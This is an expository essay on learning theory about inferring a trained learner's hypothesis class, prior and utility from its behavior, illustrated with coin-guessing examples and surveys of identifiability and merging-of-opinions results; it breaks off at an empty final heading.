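# Inferring a trained learner's implicit hypothesis class, prior and utility when many fit its behavior

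## What it means for a learner to have an implicit hypothesis class, prior and utility

Learning theory describes a learner by the possibilities it allows for, the weight it gives each of them before seeing any data, and the goal it pursues. An engineer specifies all three before running a textbook algorithm, but nobody specifies them for a large neural network. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, and any assumptions it ends up with are implicit in its behavior. Working out which assumptions and goal would account for that behavior would help people predict what the network will do in untested conditions. However, many different combinations of assumptions and goals usually account for the same behavior equally well.

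### An agent that guesses coin tosses

Suppose an agent guesses how a coin will land, sees how it lands, and repeats this forever. Each guess is an *action* and each landing is an *observation*. A *history* is the record of all actions and observations so far. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each action, after any history. One simple policy, majority guessing, guesses whichever face has come up more often and picks at random when the two are tied.

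An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each observation after any history and action. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time is an environment, and so is a machine that alternates heads and tails. In this game the guesses don't affect the coin, but in general an environment may respond to the agent's actions. These definitions follow *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, which illustrates them with a bird that steps on levers for seeds.

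A *hypothesis class*, H, is the set of environments that a learner, under a given description of it, considers possible. A *prior*, ζ, is the weight the learner gives each environment before seeing any data. A *utility*, U, assigns a score to each whole history, and the learner maximizes the expected score. In the coin game, let U be one point per correct guess, let H contain every coin with a fixed bias, and let ζ spread its weight evenly over the biases. Bayes' rule then shifts weight toward the biases that fit the observed tosses. After k heads in n tosses, the learner's probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

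That forecast comes from the *mixture*, the predictive distribution that averages the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. A policy is *Bayes-optimal* if no other policy has higher expected utility under the mixture. With one point per correct guess, the Bayes-optimal policy guesses the face whose probability exceeds one half, which under Laplace's rule is the face that has come up more often. Majority guessing is therefore Bayes-optimal for this class, prior and utility.

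*Regret* measures how much worse a policy does in an environment than the best policy for that environment. For the 60% coin, the best policy always guesses heads. Majority guessing is expected to make 2.5 fewer correct guesses than that policy over infinitely many tosses, so its regret per toss approaches zero. *Bayesian regret* is the average regret across H, weighted by ζ. A class is *learnable* if an agent can bring its regret toward zero in every environment in the class as it cares more about the distant future, which gives it time to explore.

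Not every class is learnable. The primer borrows an example from the AI theorist Marcus Hutter in which a first move to the left leads to heaven forever and a first move to the right leads to hell forever. If a class contains both this environment and its mirror image, no policy has low regret in both. An irreversible mistake of this kind is called a *trap*. The real world has many traps, but most regret theorems assume there are none.

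### Hypotheses that leave things open

The standard guarantees also assume that the true environment belongs to H, a condition called *realizability*. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an essay from the same series as the primer, shows how badly a learner can do without it. A machine produces one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. At the end of each run, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about two thirds to the face that will not appear in the next run. A learner that always guesses the face it has seen more often will keep getting about a third of the tosses wrong, even though the pattern is simple. Enlarging H to include this pattern would solve the problem for this machine, but no enlargement would make H include the real world, which contains the computer that the learner runs on and much else that is too complex for the learner to simulate.

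Infra-Bayesianism, a framework the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, addresses this by changing what a hypothesis is. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to every event. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, in its simplest form, is a *credal set*, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set also contains every weighted average of its members. For a single coin toss, it might contain every chance of heads from 0.3 to 0.45, without specifying where in that range the truth lies. When actions matter, the hypothesis needs such a set for each action the agent might take. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* uses models of this form, with a convex set for each decision.

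In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained that the learner still has a prior, but over sets of distributions. Adapted to coins, her example of a hypothesis could be that every odd-numbered toss lands heads. This hypothesis contains every distribution for which that is true, whatever happens on the even-numbered tosses, even if they follow a pattern too complex for any computer. Averaging over the set doesn't have the same effect, because the average is a single distribution, which assigns definite probabilities to the even-numbered tosses too.

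An infra-Bayesian learner scores a policy under each hypothesis by its worst-case expected utility, the lowest value that any distribution in the set gives it. Regret is then the gap between a policy's worst case and the best worst case that any policy could achieve. The resulting guarantee is that if the true environment lies in one of the sets, the agent will eventually do at least about as well as the worst case in that set allows. In the example, it will eventually get at least about half its guesses right, however the even tosses fall.

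Worst-case reasoning can also change what an agent chooses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a predictor, Omega, that has two yes-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks the agent one of them. The agent can decline to bet, or bet on an answer and win $1.10 if right or lose $1 if wrong. A Bayesian who assumes that its bets don't influence the right answer expects to gain five cents, so it bets. But Omega foresees the agent's bets and, whenever the agent would get at least one question wrong, asks such a question. This happens three times in four, so the agent loses 47.5 cents on average. An agent whose hypothesis is the set of all the ways Omega might choose the question finds that every bet loses money in the worst case, so it declines.

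### From capability to a regret guarantee

The code of a deep network doesn't specify a hypothesis class, prior or utility. The reason to apply these concepts anyway is that a capable system does well in many environments, including many that its builders never listed. By definition, it has low regret on the set of environments where it does nearly as well as any policy could. This becomes interesting if the set is rich and has an orderly description of its own, because then the system behaves like a learner for a recognizable class.

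In a comment on Steven Byrnes's essay *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claimed that a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns by trial, error and reward) must have vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior to count as reasonable. She included deep reinforcement learning, adding that nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior. The claim is partly a definition of "reasonable", and it depends mostly on what "natural" means, since every policy has low regret against some hypothesis class tailored to it.

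Her overview of her research program, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), offers evidence from biology. Evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets. That would be a strange accident if human learning were guaranteed to work only in the environments that shaped it.

There is also an argument from computation. Efficient algorithms with provable guarantees exist for some classes, such as environments with a small number of states and no traps, but these classes are far too simple to describe the world. Other classes, such as all short programs that run within a fixed time limit, are too rich for any efficient algorithm. Kosoy has suggested that there is a class between these extremes that is small enough to learn and rich enough to be useful, and that its existence is the simplest explanation for the success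 of deep learning, in which fairly simple, general-purpose algorithms solve a great range of problems. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls it plausible that transformers, the networks behind current language models, already learn such a class. This inference to the best explanation gives a reason to look for the class but very little help in identifying what it contains.

Byrnes suspects that a program which only shifts weight among hypotheses will stall well below human ability. He also suspects that a system able to invent new concepts must pursue goals in its own thinking, in which case it may have no provable regret bound. That would be a serious problem for anyone who wants a proof, but less of a problem for the idea that a capable system has some description as a learner, because a system can have low regret without anyone being able to prove it.

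*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that an agent with low regret must have some structure. It considers an agent that has to bet, at the outset, on whether an action in some state will lead to a particular next state at most k times in n tries, or more than k times. As k rises, the agent switches to betting on "at most k", and an observer can infer the probability it is acting on from the k at which it switches. If the agent's average regret over all such bets is low, its policy is enough to recover approximate transition probabilities. The error is roughly the sum of a term that shrinks as one over the square root of n and a term proportional to the regret.

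The result applies only when the agent can see the environment's full state. Nayebi notes that when part of the state is hidden, different hidden dynamics can produce identical behavior on every goal up to a given length. The observer also recovers only a model of the environment the agent is competent in, and can't tell from those probabilities which other environments the agent would have been ready to learn or what weights it would have given them.

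### Many descriptions of one policy

A *description* is a triple D = (H, ζ, U) offered as an account of a policy. Each description gives every policy a value:

V(π; D) = the sum over h in H of ζ(h) × E[U | π, h],

where E[U | π, h] is the expected utility of following π in environment h. If the hypotheses are credal sets, the worst-case expected value takes the place of the ordinary one. Now let F(D) be the set of policies whose value comes within some small tolerance ε of the best achievable. F is a map from descriptions to the policies they make near-optimal. The problem is to run it backward, from a policy to the description behind it.

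F is many-to-one, because each description in the table makes majority guessing exactly optimal, even without the tolerance.

| Description | Hypothesis class | Prior | Utility | Chance of heads after 9 heads and 1 tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coins | every fixed bias from 0 to 1 | uniform | one point per correct guess | 0.83 |
| Two coins | biases of 0.4 and 0.6 | half each | one point per correct guess | 0.59 |
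| Contrarian | one machine that shows the rarer face 70% of the time, and is fair when the faces are level | all the weight on that machine | one point per wrong guess | 0.30 |

The all-coins and two-coins learners agree because both priors treat heads and tails alike. Under any such prior that gives some weight to a biased coin that can land either way, the face that is ahead is the better bet. The contrarian learner's prior favors the face that is behind, but its utility rewards wrong bets, so it also bets on the face that is ahead. Ambiguity also arises more generally because H and ζ affect V only through the mixture, so any two ways of splitting the same mixture into hypotheses make the same policies optimal.

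A regret guarantee shows that a system learns a class of environments, but it leaves the system's prior almost entirely open. A prior is *non-dogmatic* if it gives every environment in the class some weight above zero. The primer proves that if a countable class is learnable, then any learner that is Bayes-optimal for a non-dogmatic prior on the class will learn it.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a paper on inferring what people want from which outcomes they prefer, uses a term from statistics. It calls a model *identifiable* if unlimited data generated by the model would be enough to recover its parameters. If two parameter settings produce the same behavior, no amount of data can distinguish them. Descriptions of a learner's hypothesis class, prior and utility would be identifiable if no two of them led to the same policy, but more than one description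 leads to majority guessing, and the same is true of any other policy one might care about.

*Partial identification* has the more modest aim of working out what the evidence does settle. The *identified set* contains all the descriptions compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions. Suppose an observer knows the whole majority-guessing policy and assumes that the agent's utility rewards correct guesses, that its guesses have no effect on the coin, and that it is exactly Bayes-optimal. The assumption about utility rules out the contrarian. The identified set then contains every class and prior whose mixture gives the leading face a probability of at least one half after every history, and gives each face exactly one half when they are level. So the observer knows which face, if either, the agent considers more likely after each history, but not how much more likely. With a real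 system, the evidence is a finite set of tests, so the identified set is even larger.

Inferences from behavior also depend on the assumed link between values and choices. Research on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behavior, makes that link explicit. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats each behavioral model as a function from rewards to policies. One of its models is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which picks better actions more often but not always. If coin guessers behaved that way and we knew how noisy they were, their choices would distinguish the first two rows of the table, because a learner with a forecast of 0.83 would guess heads more reliably than one with a forecast of 0.59. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*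 (2017) that behavior reveals nothing about reward without assumptions about how the agent plans, and that preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem.

No single paper appears to pose the problem of inferring a learner's hypothesis class, prior and utility together. Inverse reinforcement learning is mostly used to infer the reward. Economists who estimate structural models of choice try to infer beliefs too. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the aim as inverting a decision rule to recover the discount factor, rewards and beliefs that generate it. Their framework represents beliefs as one set of transition probabilities, without a class of alternative environments. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* comes closest. It poses the question of whether an agent's utility function and prior can both be inferred from its policy,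 but for simplicity starts with the case in which the prior is known.

### Two things called a network's prior

When the learner is a neural network, "prior" has two common meanings. *Training bias* is the tendency of a training procedure to find some functions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. The *in-context prior* is the prior that best describes how a trained network with fixed weights updates on the data in its input.

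Suppose we train a network to forecast coin tosses, using sequences from coins with biases of 0.4 and 0.6 in equal numbers. If training goes well, the network will give heads a probability of about 0.59 after seeing nine heads in ten tosses, and its in-context prior will be the two-coins prior from the table. Many other functions would have fitted the training sequences just as well but would differ elsewhere, for example on sequences longer than any in the data. Training bias is the procedure's tendency to produce some of these functions rather than others. It amounts to weights on entire forecasting rules, whereas the in-context prior puts weights on coins, so a procedure could strongly favor simple rules and still produce a network that gives no extra weight to simple coins.

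Kosoy's claim about deep reinforcement learning concerns the training algorithm, which sees rewards and adjusts the weights. Someone who asks what a deployed model assumes about its user is usually asking about a different learner, the finished network. Byrnes's essay makes a similar distinction for brains, between the evolution that shaped them and learning within a lifetime. The training algorithm and the finished network both have policies, and each can have its own hypothesis class, prior and utility, so evidence about one is at best indirect evidence about the other.

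### What people want the structure for

The oldest reason to infer preferences is to predict behavior when conditions change. Rawat and Rust contrast structural models with *reduced-form* ones, which summarize behavior without inferring preferences. Their example is Denmark's tax on new cars, which had long been among the highest in the world and had hardly varied, so past data could not show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences and used them to compute how owners would respond to other tax rates. By their estimates, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on gasoline could leave most Danes better off, raise revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

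In a modified version of the coin-guessing game, the agent may pass, a correct guess wins one point, and a wrong guess loses two. Betting then raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above two thirds. After nine heads in ten, the all-coins learner bets on heads. The two-coins learner always passes, because its forecast can never rise above 0.6. An observer who had watched a million rounds of the original game and picked the wrong row of the table would mispredict what the learner does in this one.

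Others want to infer a learner's goals. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists two uses for a theory that could identify which systems are agents and what kind. One is learning human values by treating people as the agents. The other is studying agents that form by accident, for instance inside a network trained for something else. The contrarian row is the worrying one for both uses, because an observer who attributes the wrong beliefs to an agent can infer the exact opposite of its goal.

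A third motive is to apply theorems about learners to real systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute argues that aligning AI systems robustly depends on steering what they learn as well as evaluating the final result, and that a theory of training could make it possible to predict when a model is likely to start scheming. Kosoy's program aims to prove that a given design is safe, which would take more than a regret bound. She argues that if an AI's starting beliefs differ enough from its user's, it may converge on a hypothesis the user would never have endorsed and act on it with catastrophic results. Ruling that out for an existing system would require knowing which hypotheses the system allows for and how much weight it gives them.

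## Different hypothesis classes behind the same predictions

Many hypothesis classes, each with a suitable prior, average to the same mixture, so an observer can know everything a learner predicts without knowing which hypotheses it is weighing. The choice among these classes affects any claim about regret, but not which policies are optimal.

### One coin, three hypothesis classes

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 3/4 of the time and the other 1/4 of the time. An agent guesses each toss and wins a point for each correct guess. Heads and tails are equally likely on the first toss, so any guess is wrong with probability 1/2. If that toss lands heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the heads-leaning coin from 1/2 to 3/4. The chance of heads on the second toss is then 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8, so the best guess is heads, and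 it is wrong with probability 3/8. By symmetry, if the first toss lands tails, the best second guess is tails, which is also wrong with probability 3/8.

An observer could describe this guesser in at least three ways:

- **Two coins.** The class contains the two coins, with half the weight on each.
- **One compound process.** The class contains a single environment, in which the first toss is fair, the second repeats the first with probability 5/8, and so on.
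- **Fixed sequences.** Each hypothesis is one infinite sequence of heads and tails that was settled in advance. The prior gives any group of sequences the same probability that the two-coin setup gives it.

All three descriptions lead to the same forecast after every history, and so to the same best guesses. The expected regret differs:

| Hypothesis class | Errors of someone who knows the true hypothesis | Regret on toss one | Regret on toss two | Regret per toss in the long run |
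|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins | 1/4 of tosses | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| One compound process | the same as the guesser's | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed sequences | none | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The guesser's total regret against the two coins, over infinitely many tosses, is exactly one correct guess. It has nothing to learn against the compound process, so its regret there is always zero. Its regret against the fixed sequences never falls below a quarter of a point per toss, because someone who knew the sequence would never miss. How well the same guesser learns therefore depends on the hypothesis class it is judged against.

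The formula for Bayesian regret explains the disagreement:

Bayesian regret of π = (the sum over h in H of ζ(h) × V\*(h)) − V(π),

where V\*(h) is the best expected utility that any policy could achieve in environment h, and V(π) is the policy's own expected utility under the mixture. Only V\* depends on how the observer splits the mixture. Splitting a hypothesis into finer ones can raise regret but never lower it, since someone who knows more about the environment can do at least as well. Kosoy has made the same point about infra-Bayesian learners: regret depends on how one decomposes the prior into hypotheses, but performance under the prior does not. It therefore makes sense to talk about the optimal policy even for a prior whose hypotheses no agent could learn.

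Many other splits give the same mixture. For any number a between 1/2 and 1, one hypothesis can be that the coin is heads-leaning with probability a and the other that it is tails-leaning with probability a, with half the weight on each. Their average is the same mixture for every a. At a = 1 the hypotheses are the two coins, and at a = 1/2 both are the compound process. The regret on the first toss is a/2 − 1/4, so an observer can get any regret from 0 to 0.25 for the same guess by choosing a.

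### What a regret guarantee leaves open

A low-regret claim has content only once someone has named the class, since the guesser has no regret at all against the compound process. Even then, the claim fits many priors. Suppose a policy has Bayesian regret R under the prior ζ, and an observer wants to know how it would score under another prior, ζ′, on the same class. Regret is never negative, so

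(the sum over h of ζ′(h) × regret in h) ≤ R × (the largest value of ζ′(h)/ζ(h)).

With two environments, R = 2, ζ = (0.5, 0.5) and ζ′ = (0.9, 0.1), the largest ratio of ζ′ to ζ is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the regret under ζ′ is at most 1.8 × 2 = 3.6. It reaches 3.6 if the policy's regret is 4 in the first environment and 0 in the second. If those two regrets are swapped, the regret under ζ′ is 0.4, and if both are 2, it is 2 under either prior.

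If regret vanishes under ζ, it also vanishes under every prior ζ′ for which the ratio ζ′/ζ is bounded. A numerical guarantee is a little more informative when the class is large, because moving from equal weights on a million environments to all the weight on one of them multiplies the bound by a million, which could make it useless. The bound also fails if ζ gives no weight to an environment that ζ′ allows, because the policy might do arbitrarily badly there.

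### Looking for a natural split

An observer can reduce the ambiguity by restricting what counts as a hypothesis. A sequence of tosses is *exchangeable* if the probability of any run of results depends on how many heads and tails it contains but not on their order. Bruno de Finetti proved that every exchangeable sequence is a mixture of coins with fixed biases, and that only one prior over the biases produces it. If the observer allows only coins with fixed biases as hypotheses, the guesser above can only have the two-coin class, with half the weight on each coin.

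This uniqueness requires the learner's forecasts for every possible run, not just for the next toss. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) gives an example in which components each fail with probability 0.1. If the forecaster is certain of that rate, the chance that four components all fail is 1 in 10,000. If the forecaster instead thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the forecast for a single component is still 0.1, but four failures are more than six times as likely. In general, a forecast for a run of k results depends on the first k moments of the forecaster's beliefs about the rate (its average, its average square, and so on), so each longer run can reveal more about those beliefs.

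Most environments are not exchangeable, since order usually matters. In *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning*, Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1997) looked for a preferred split in a wider range of cases. They begin with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, which can be represented as a set of coins, a single process or a set of fixed sequences. They propose two requirements for the preferred split.

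The components must be *learnable*, meaning that a forecaster who starts with only the mixture will, after enough data, make nearly the same predictions as one who knows the true component. (The learnability of a class is a different concept, which concerns regret.) Fixed sequences are not learnable in this sense, because someone who knew the sequence would be certain of the next toss, while the forecaster would still be uncertain after any number of tosses.

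The components must also *follow patterns*, meaning that for someone who knows the component, the history so far makes almost no difference to the probabilities of events far enough in the future. A coin with a known bias meets this condition, as does a simple weather model in which today's rain affects the chance of rain tomorrow but barely affects the chance a year from now. The compound process does not, because a long run of heads raises the chance of heads at every later toss, however distant.

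Selecting the coins takes both conditions, because learnability keeps the split from being too fine and the pattern requirement keeps it from being too coarse. If an observer divides the original process into "the bias is below one half" and "the bias is above one half", a forecaster can learn which is true, but neither part follows a pattern, since the tosses still give information about the exact bias. The blends of the two coins with a strictly between 1/2 and 1 fail for the same reason.

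Jackson and colleagues prove that a split with both properties exists whenever the process is *asymptotically mixing*, and that any two such splits are asymptotically equivalent. Asymptotic mixing means that, for any tolerance δ, after some finite number of observations, learning about a near event changes the probability of a sufficiently distant one by a factor within δ of 1. Early events, such as the choice of coin, may have permanent effects, but events that come arbitrarily late may not. Any mixture of Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, satisfies the condition.

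The theorem does not cover a process that keeps introducing new coins. In one of the paper's examples, the dates fall into infinitely many groups, and each group has its own coin with an independently chosen bias. However long the observer waits, some later tosses will use coins it has never seen. Someone who knew all the biases would always have an advantage on a sizable share of the tosses, so any split of the process fine enough to follow its patterns is too fine to learn. The theorem might likewise fail to provide a natural hypothesis class for a learner whose world keeps producing new kinds of things.

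Even some *stationary* processes, whose statistics don't depend on when the observer starts watching, fall outside the theorem. The standard way to split such a process, called the ergodic decomposition, is by the long-run frequencies of every possible block of outcomes. Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014), in *Learning the Ergodic Decomposition*, describe a country where war breaks out in any period with probability 1/2. In peacetime, the economy is good or bad according to a fixed but unknown rule, which depends only on how long the peace has lasted. Whenever peace lasts longer than ever before, the observer has to guess the state of the economy, while someone who knew the rule would not. Peace keeps reaching new record lengths, so the observer's forecasts never settle permanently on those of someone who knew the rule. But new records become rarer, and Al-Najjar and Shmaya prove that for every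 stationary process the observer's forecasts are close to the informed forecasts in all but a vanishing share of periods. They also point out a gap in the proof by Jackson and colleagues, which assumed a fact that other mathematicians proved only later.

The theorem establishes uniqueness only up to asymptotic equivalence, which ignores temporary differences. Suppose every toss is fair. We can describe the tosses with one hypothesis, a fair coin, or with two equally likely hypotheses under which the first toss has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of landing heads and all later tosses are fair. These descriptions are equivalent under the definition. They would still be equivalent if they differed in the same way for the first million tosses, which may be more than anyone will ever see.

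The theorem's only input is the mixture, so it can't show how a learner works inside. Suppose three programs play the coin game. One keeps a running weight for each of the two coins. Another looks up its forecast in a table with an entry for every history up to some length. A third stores a library of sequences, discards those that don't match the tosses so far, and counts how many of the rest have heads next. With a large enough table and library, their forecasts will be practically the same for as long as anyone plays. The theorem picks out the two coins for all three programs, although only the first represents the coins internally.

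Choosing learnable patterns is therefore a convention about which hypotheses are useful to an observer. It is sensible because it gives a precise meaning to "natural" in Kosoy's claim about regret, and in the coin game it selects the description under which the guesser has something to learn and learns it. In the published version of their paper, *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning* (1999), Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky renamed the second requirement "sufficient for prediction", which makes its purpose clearer. Finding out whether a network has separate internal representations of the two coins requires a different kind of evidence.

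### Does the split mean anything?

A similar disagreement arose over *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized prediction method that covers every hypothesis a computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with short programs. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (Lang, 2025) shows that two different priors over hypotheses lead to the same predictive distribution, up to a constant factor. One prior weights a hypothesis by the length of its shortest description. The other uses the probability that random code produces the hypothesis, so having many long descriptions can also increase its weight.

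When a reader asked in what sense the priors differ if the predictions don't, Lang replied with an example with three machines. Two of them, T0 and T1, turn random bits into sequences in different ways. The third, T, uses its first random bit to decide which of the other two to imitate, so running T is the same as running T0 or T1 with equal probability. A prior that gives each machine a third of the weight therefore produces the same mixture as one that gives half to T0, half to T1 and nothing to T. Lang considers these different priors. The reader considered them two ways of writing down the same state of belief, and thought that fixing the mixture settled every real choice.

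One of Lang's reasons for caring about the difference was that a prior with all its weight on T can't update, whereas a prior split between T0 and T1 can. This was overstated, as Lang conceded, because T's own forecasts shift toward whichever of T0 and T1 fits the data better, so the updating still happens inside the hypothesis.

Another reason was that the prior affects what one can prove. The total expected error of the mixture's predictions is at most the logarithm of one over the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If T0 is the truth, the bound is log 3 under the first prior and log 2 under the second. As Lang notes, the actual error is the same either way. Since both priors produce the same mixture, anyone who wants the tighter bound can use the second prior in the proof. The split's usefulness in proofs gives little reason to attribute it to the predictor.

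A later comment gave the most persuasive reason the split can matter, which is that some theoretical agents, including ones designed to seek knowledge, use the weights on the hypotheses directly. Suppose an agent earns reward for information about which of its hypotheses is true. In the coin game, the first toss gives it about 0.19 bits of information if its hypotheses are the two coins, a full bit if they are fixed sequences, and none if it has only the compound process. Such an agent might give something up to see a toss under one split and refuse to under another. The same comment added that this dependence is arguably a defect in the design of those agents. The reader was right that the split has no effect on the behavior of an agent that cares only about what happens in its environment.

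Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove a more general result about two ways to build the predictive distribution in Solomonoff induction. The first feeds random bits to a universal computer, which can imitate any other computer, and records how likely each output is. The second averages all the hypotheses in a broad computable class, giving each a positive weight. Textbooks had long treated the two constructions as equivalent up to a constant factor, but the paper shows that they produce exactly the same set of distributions. Every program for the universal computer begins with a code that specifies which machine to imitate, so grouping the programs by code expresses the output distribution as a weighted average. Conversely, one can design a universal computer's codes to match any permitted set of weights. The same predictor can therefore be described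 as a machine running random programs or as a reasoner weighing every hypothesis in the class, and its predictions give no evidence for one description over the other.

However, predictions can rule some classes out. Wood and colleagues also consider *universally dominant* distributions. For each hypothesis in the class, such a distribution gives every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Every universal mixture is dominant, but some dominant distributions are not universal mixtures. A universal mixture always leaves some probability that the sequence will stop, because some programs stop producing output. A distribution that is certain to produce a first bit therefore can't be a universal mixture, even if it is dominant. In the coin game, a learner that gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any tosses and 2/3 after one head can't be using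 any prior over the two coins, because the first forecast requires equal weights, which would make the second forecast 5/8.

### How priors wash out with data

With enough data, even differences between mixtures can disappear. Solomonoff induction depends on the choice of universal computer, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) notes that the resulting priors converge as data accumulate. The classic result of this kind is a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins about two forecasters who have different priors, P and Q, watch the same sequence and update by Bayes' rule. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) explains that the forecasters' opinions about the future will converge if they agree on which events are possible. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the exact condition, which need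 not hold in both directions. If every event that is impossible under P is also impossible under Q, then on data from Q the two sets of forecasts will converge for the entire future, with probability one under Q.

The convergence can be fast. Take two learners that consider only the 3/4 and 1/4 coins, one with equal weights and one with 90% of its weight on the heads-leaning coin. Before the first toss, their probabilities of heads are 0.50 and 0.70. Once heads lead tails by five, the probabilities are 0.748 and 0.750. An observer who looked only at forecasts after long histories would learn almost nothing about the original weights. Watching one long run from the start is also limited because, as Polson and Zantedeschi put it, each infinite sequence reveals a single draw from the prior. The observer needs the learner's forecasts after many different short histories, which are available if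 someone can restart the learner at will.

A learner can fail the condition about possible events and still come to predict well. With a uniform prior over all biases, it gives zero probability to the event that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 3/4, and no amount of data will change that. Yet its forecasts for the next toss of a 3/4 coin still approach 3/4. Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, study this weaker kind of agreement, which covers only the near future and may fail at rare times. They show that it often holds when the condition of Blackwell and Dubins does not, for instance when a learner's beliefs are spread around the truth.

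Convergence also depends on where the data come from. Suppose 1,000 tosses of a fair coin produce 510 heads. The learner with a uniform prior over biases gives heads a probability of 0.51 on the next toss. The learner that considers only the two coins gives 0.75, because 20 more heads than tails make the heads-leaning coin billions of times as likely as the other. More tosses won't bring the two learners into lasting agreement, because the second one never considered a fair coin. After many observations, a learner's predictions can therefore make it obvious which possibilities it excluded, even when they no longer reveal its initial weights.

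### Beliefs that don't affect any choice

When a learner chooses what to observe, even its full policy can't reveal some of its beliefs. In a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, an agent pulls one of several arms each period and sees only that arm's result. In *Exploration and Correlation*, Piermont and Teper (2019) analyze what an observer could infer from an agent's ranking of every possible strategy for this problem.

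One of their examples has two arms that share a success rate, which is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4 and never changes. One agent believes that the arms always succeed or fail together in each period. Another believes that, once the success rate is fixed, the arms are independent. From each pull, the first agent also learns what the other arm would have done, but this doesn't help it predict the next pull, which depends only on the shared success rate. After one success, both agents give either arm a 5/8 chance of succeeding next. The two agents agree on the value of every strategy, so they have the same optimal strategies.

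Piermont and Teper prove that an agent's choices in an infinite-horizon bandit problem never reveal what it believes about correlations between arms within a period, provided its beliefs are exchangeable over time. For any such choices, exactly one exchangeable belief that fits them treats the arms as independent within each period. An observer can adopt this belief as a standard description, but again only as a convention. The agent can ignore these correlations when it plans.

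In finite problems, choices can sometimes reveal whether an agent believes the arms are correlated. Suppose there are only two periods, and the agent is sure that each arm will succeed exactly once, with either period equally likely. If one arm succeeds in the first period, an agent that thinks the arms succeed together expects both to fail next time, while one that thinks they are independent still gives the other arm an even chance. The two beliefs therefore lead to different values for the strategies. Over an infinite horizon, exchangeability rules out beliefs like these.

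In the infinite problem, even the mixture doesn't determine the correlation, because it gives probabilities only for what the agent would observe. The two beliefs about the arms count as the same environment because they agree on the probability of every result after every history and action. They differ only about the arm the agent didn't pull, but this difference can affect behavior if the task changes. Suppose the agent can now pay 0.4 points before its first pull for a ticket that wins one point if both arms succeed in the same period. The agent that expects them to succeed together gives this a probability of 1/2 and buys the ticket. The agent that considers them independent gives it 5/16 and declines.

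## Different priors and utilities behind the same choices

Even after settling on a hypothesis class, an observer can't infer a learner's prior from its choices, because the learner may care more about what happens under some hypotheses than under others. A homeowner who buys a lot of fire insurance may think a fire is likely, or may expect to need money badly after one. In the same way, an observer can change the prior they attribute to the learner, adjust the utility to compensate, and predict exactly the same behavior.

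### Trading beliefs for values

The learner's objective is the sum over h of ζ(h) × E[U | π, h]. Let ζ′ be another prior that gives weight to the same hypotheses, and multiply the utility under each hypothesis h by ζ(h)/ζ′(h). Each term of the sum becomes

ζ′(h) × (ζ(h)/ζ′(h)) × E[U | π, h] = ζ(h) × E[U | π, h],

which is what it was before. Every policy keeps its value, so the same policies remain near-optimal.

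In the guessing game with the 3/4 and 1/4 coins, an even-handed learner has the prior (0.5, 0.5) and values every correct guess at one point. A lopsided learner has the prior (0.8, 0.2). It values a correct guess at 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 points if the coin leans toward heads and at 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 points if the coin leans toward tails.

| Tosses so far | Learner | Chance of heads next | Value of guessing heads | Value of guessing tails |
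|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | even-handed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| none | lopsided | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| one tail | even-handed | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| one tail | lopsided | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.89 |

After one tail, the lopsided learner still thinks heads is more likely. It guesses tails anyway, because if that guess is correct, the coin is probably the one on which points are worth more.

More data won't make the two learners choose differently. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability it assigned to the data, then divides all the weights by their sum. Both learners multiply by the same probabilities, and the division only changes the scale. So after any history, the lopsided learner's values are the even-handed learner's values times a common factor, which is 1.43 after one tail.

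A regret guarantee doesn't distinguish the two learners either. If a policy has a regret of 2 with each coin for the even-handed learner, its regrets for the lopsided learner are 1.25 and 5. The expected regret is still 2 for both, since 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2. Prior and utility can be traded off in the same way for infra-Bayesian learners, because multiplying the utility under a hypothesis by a positive number multiplies the worst-case expected utility under that hypothesis by the same number.

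### Fixing the payoffs

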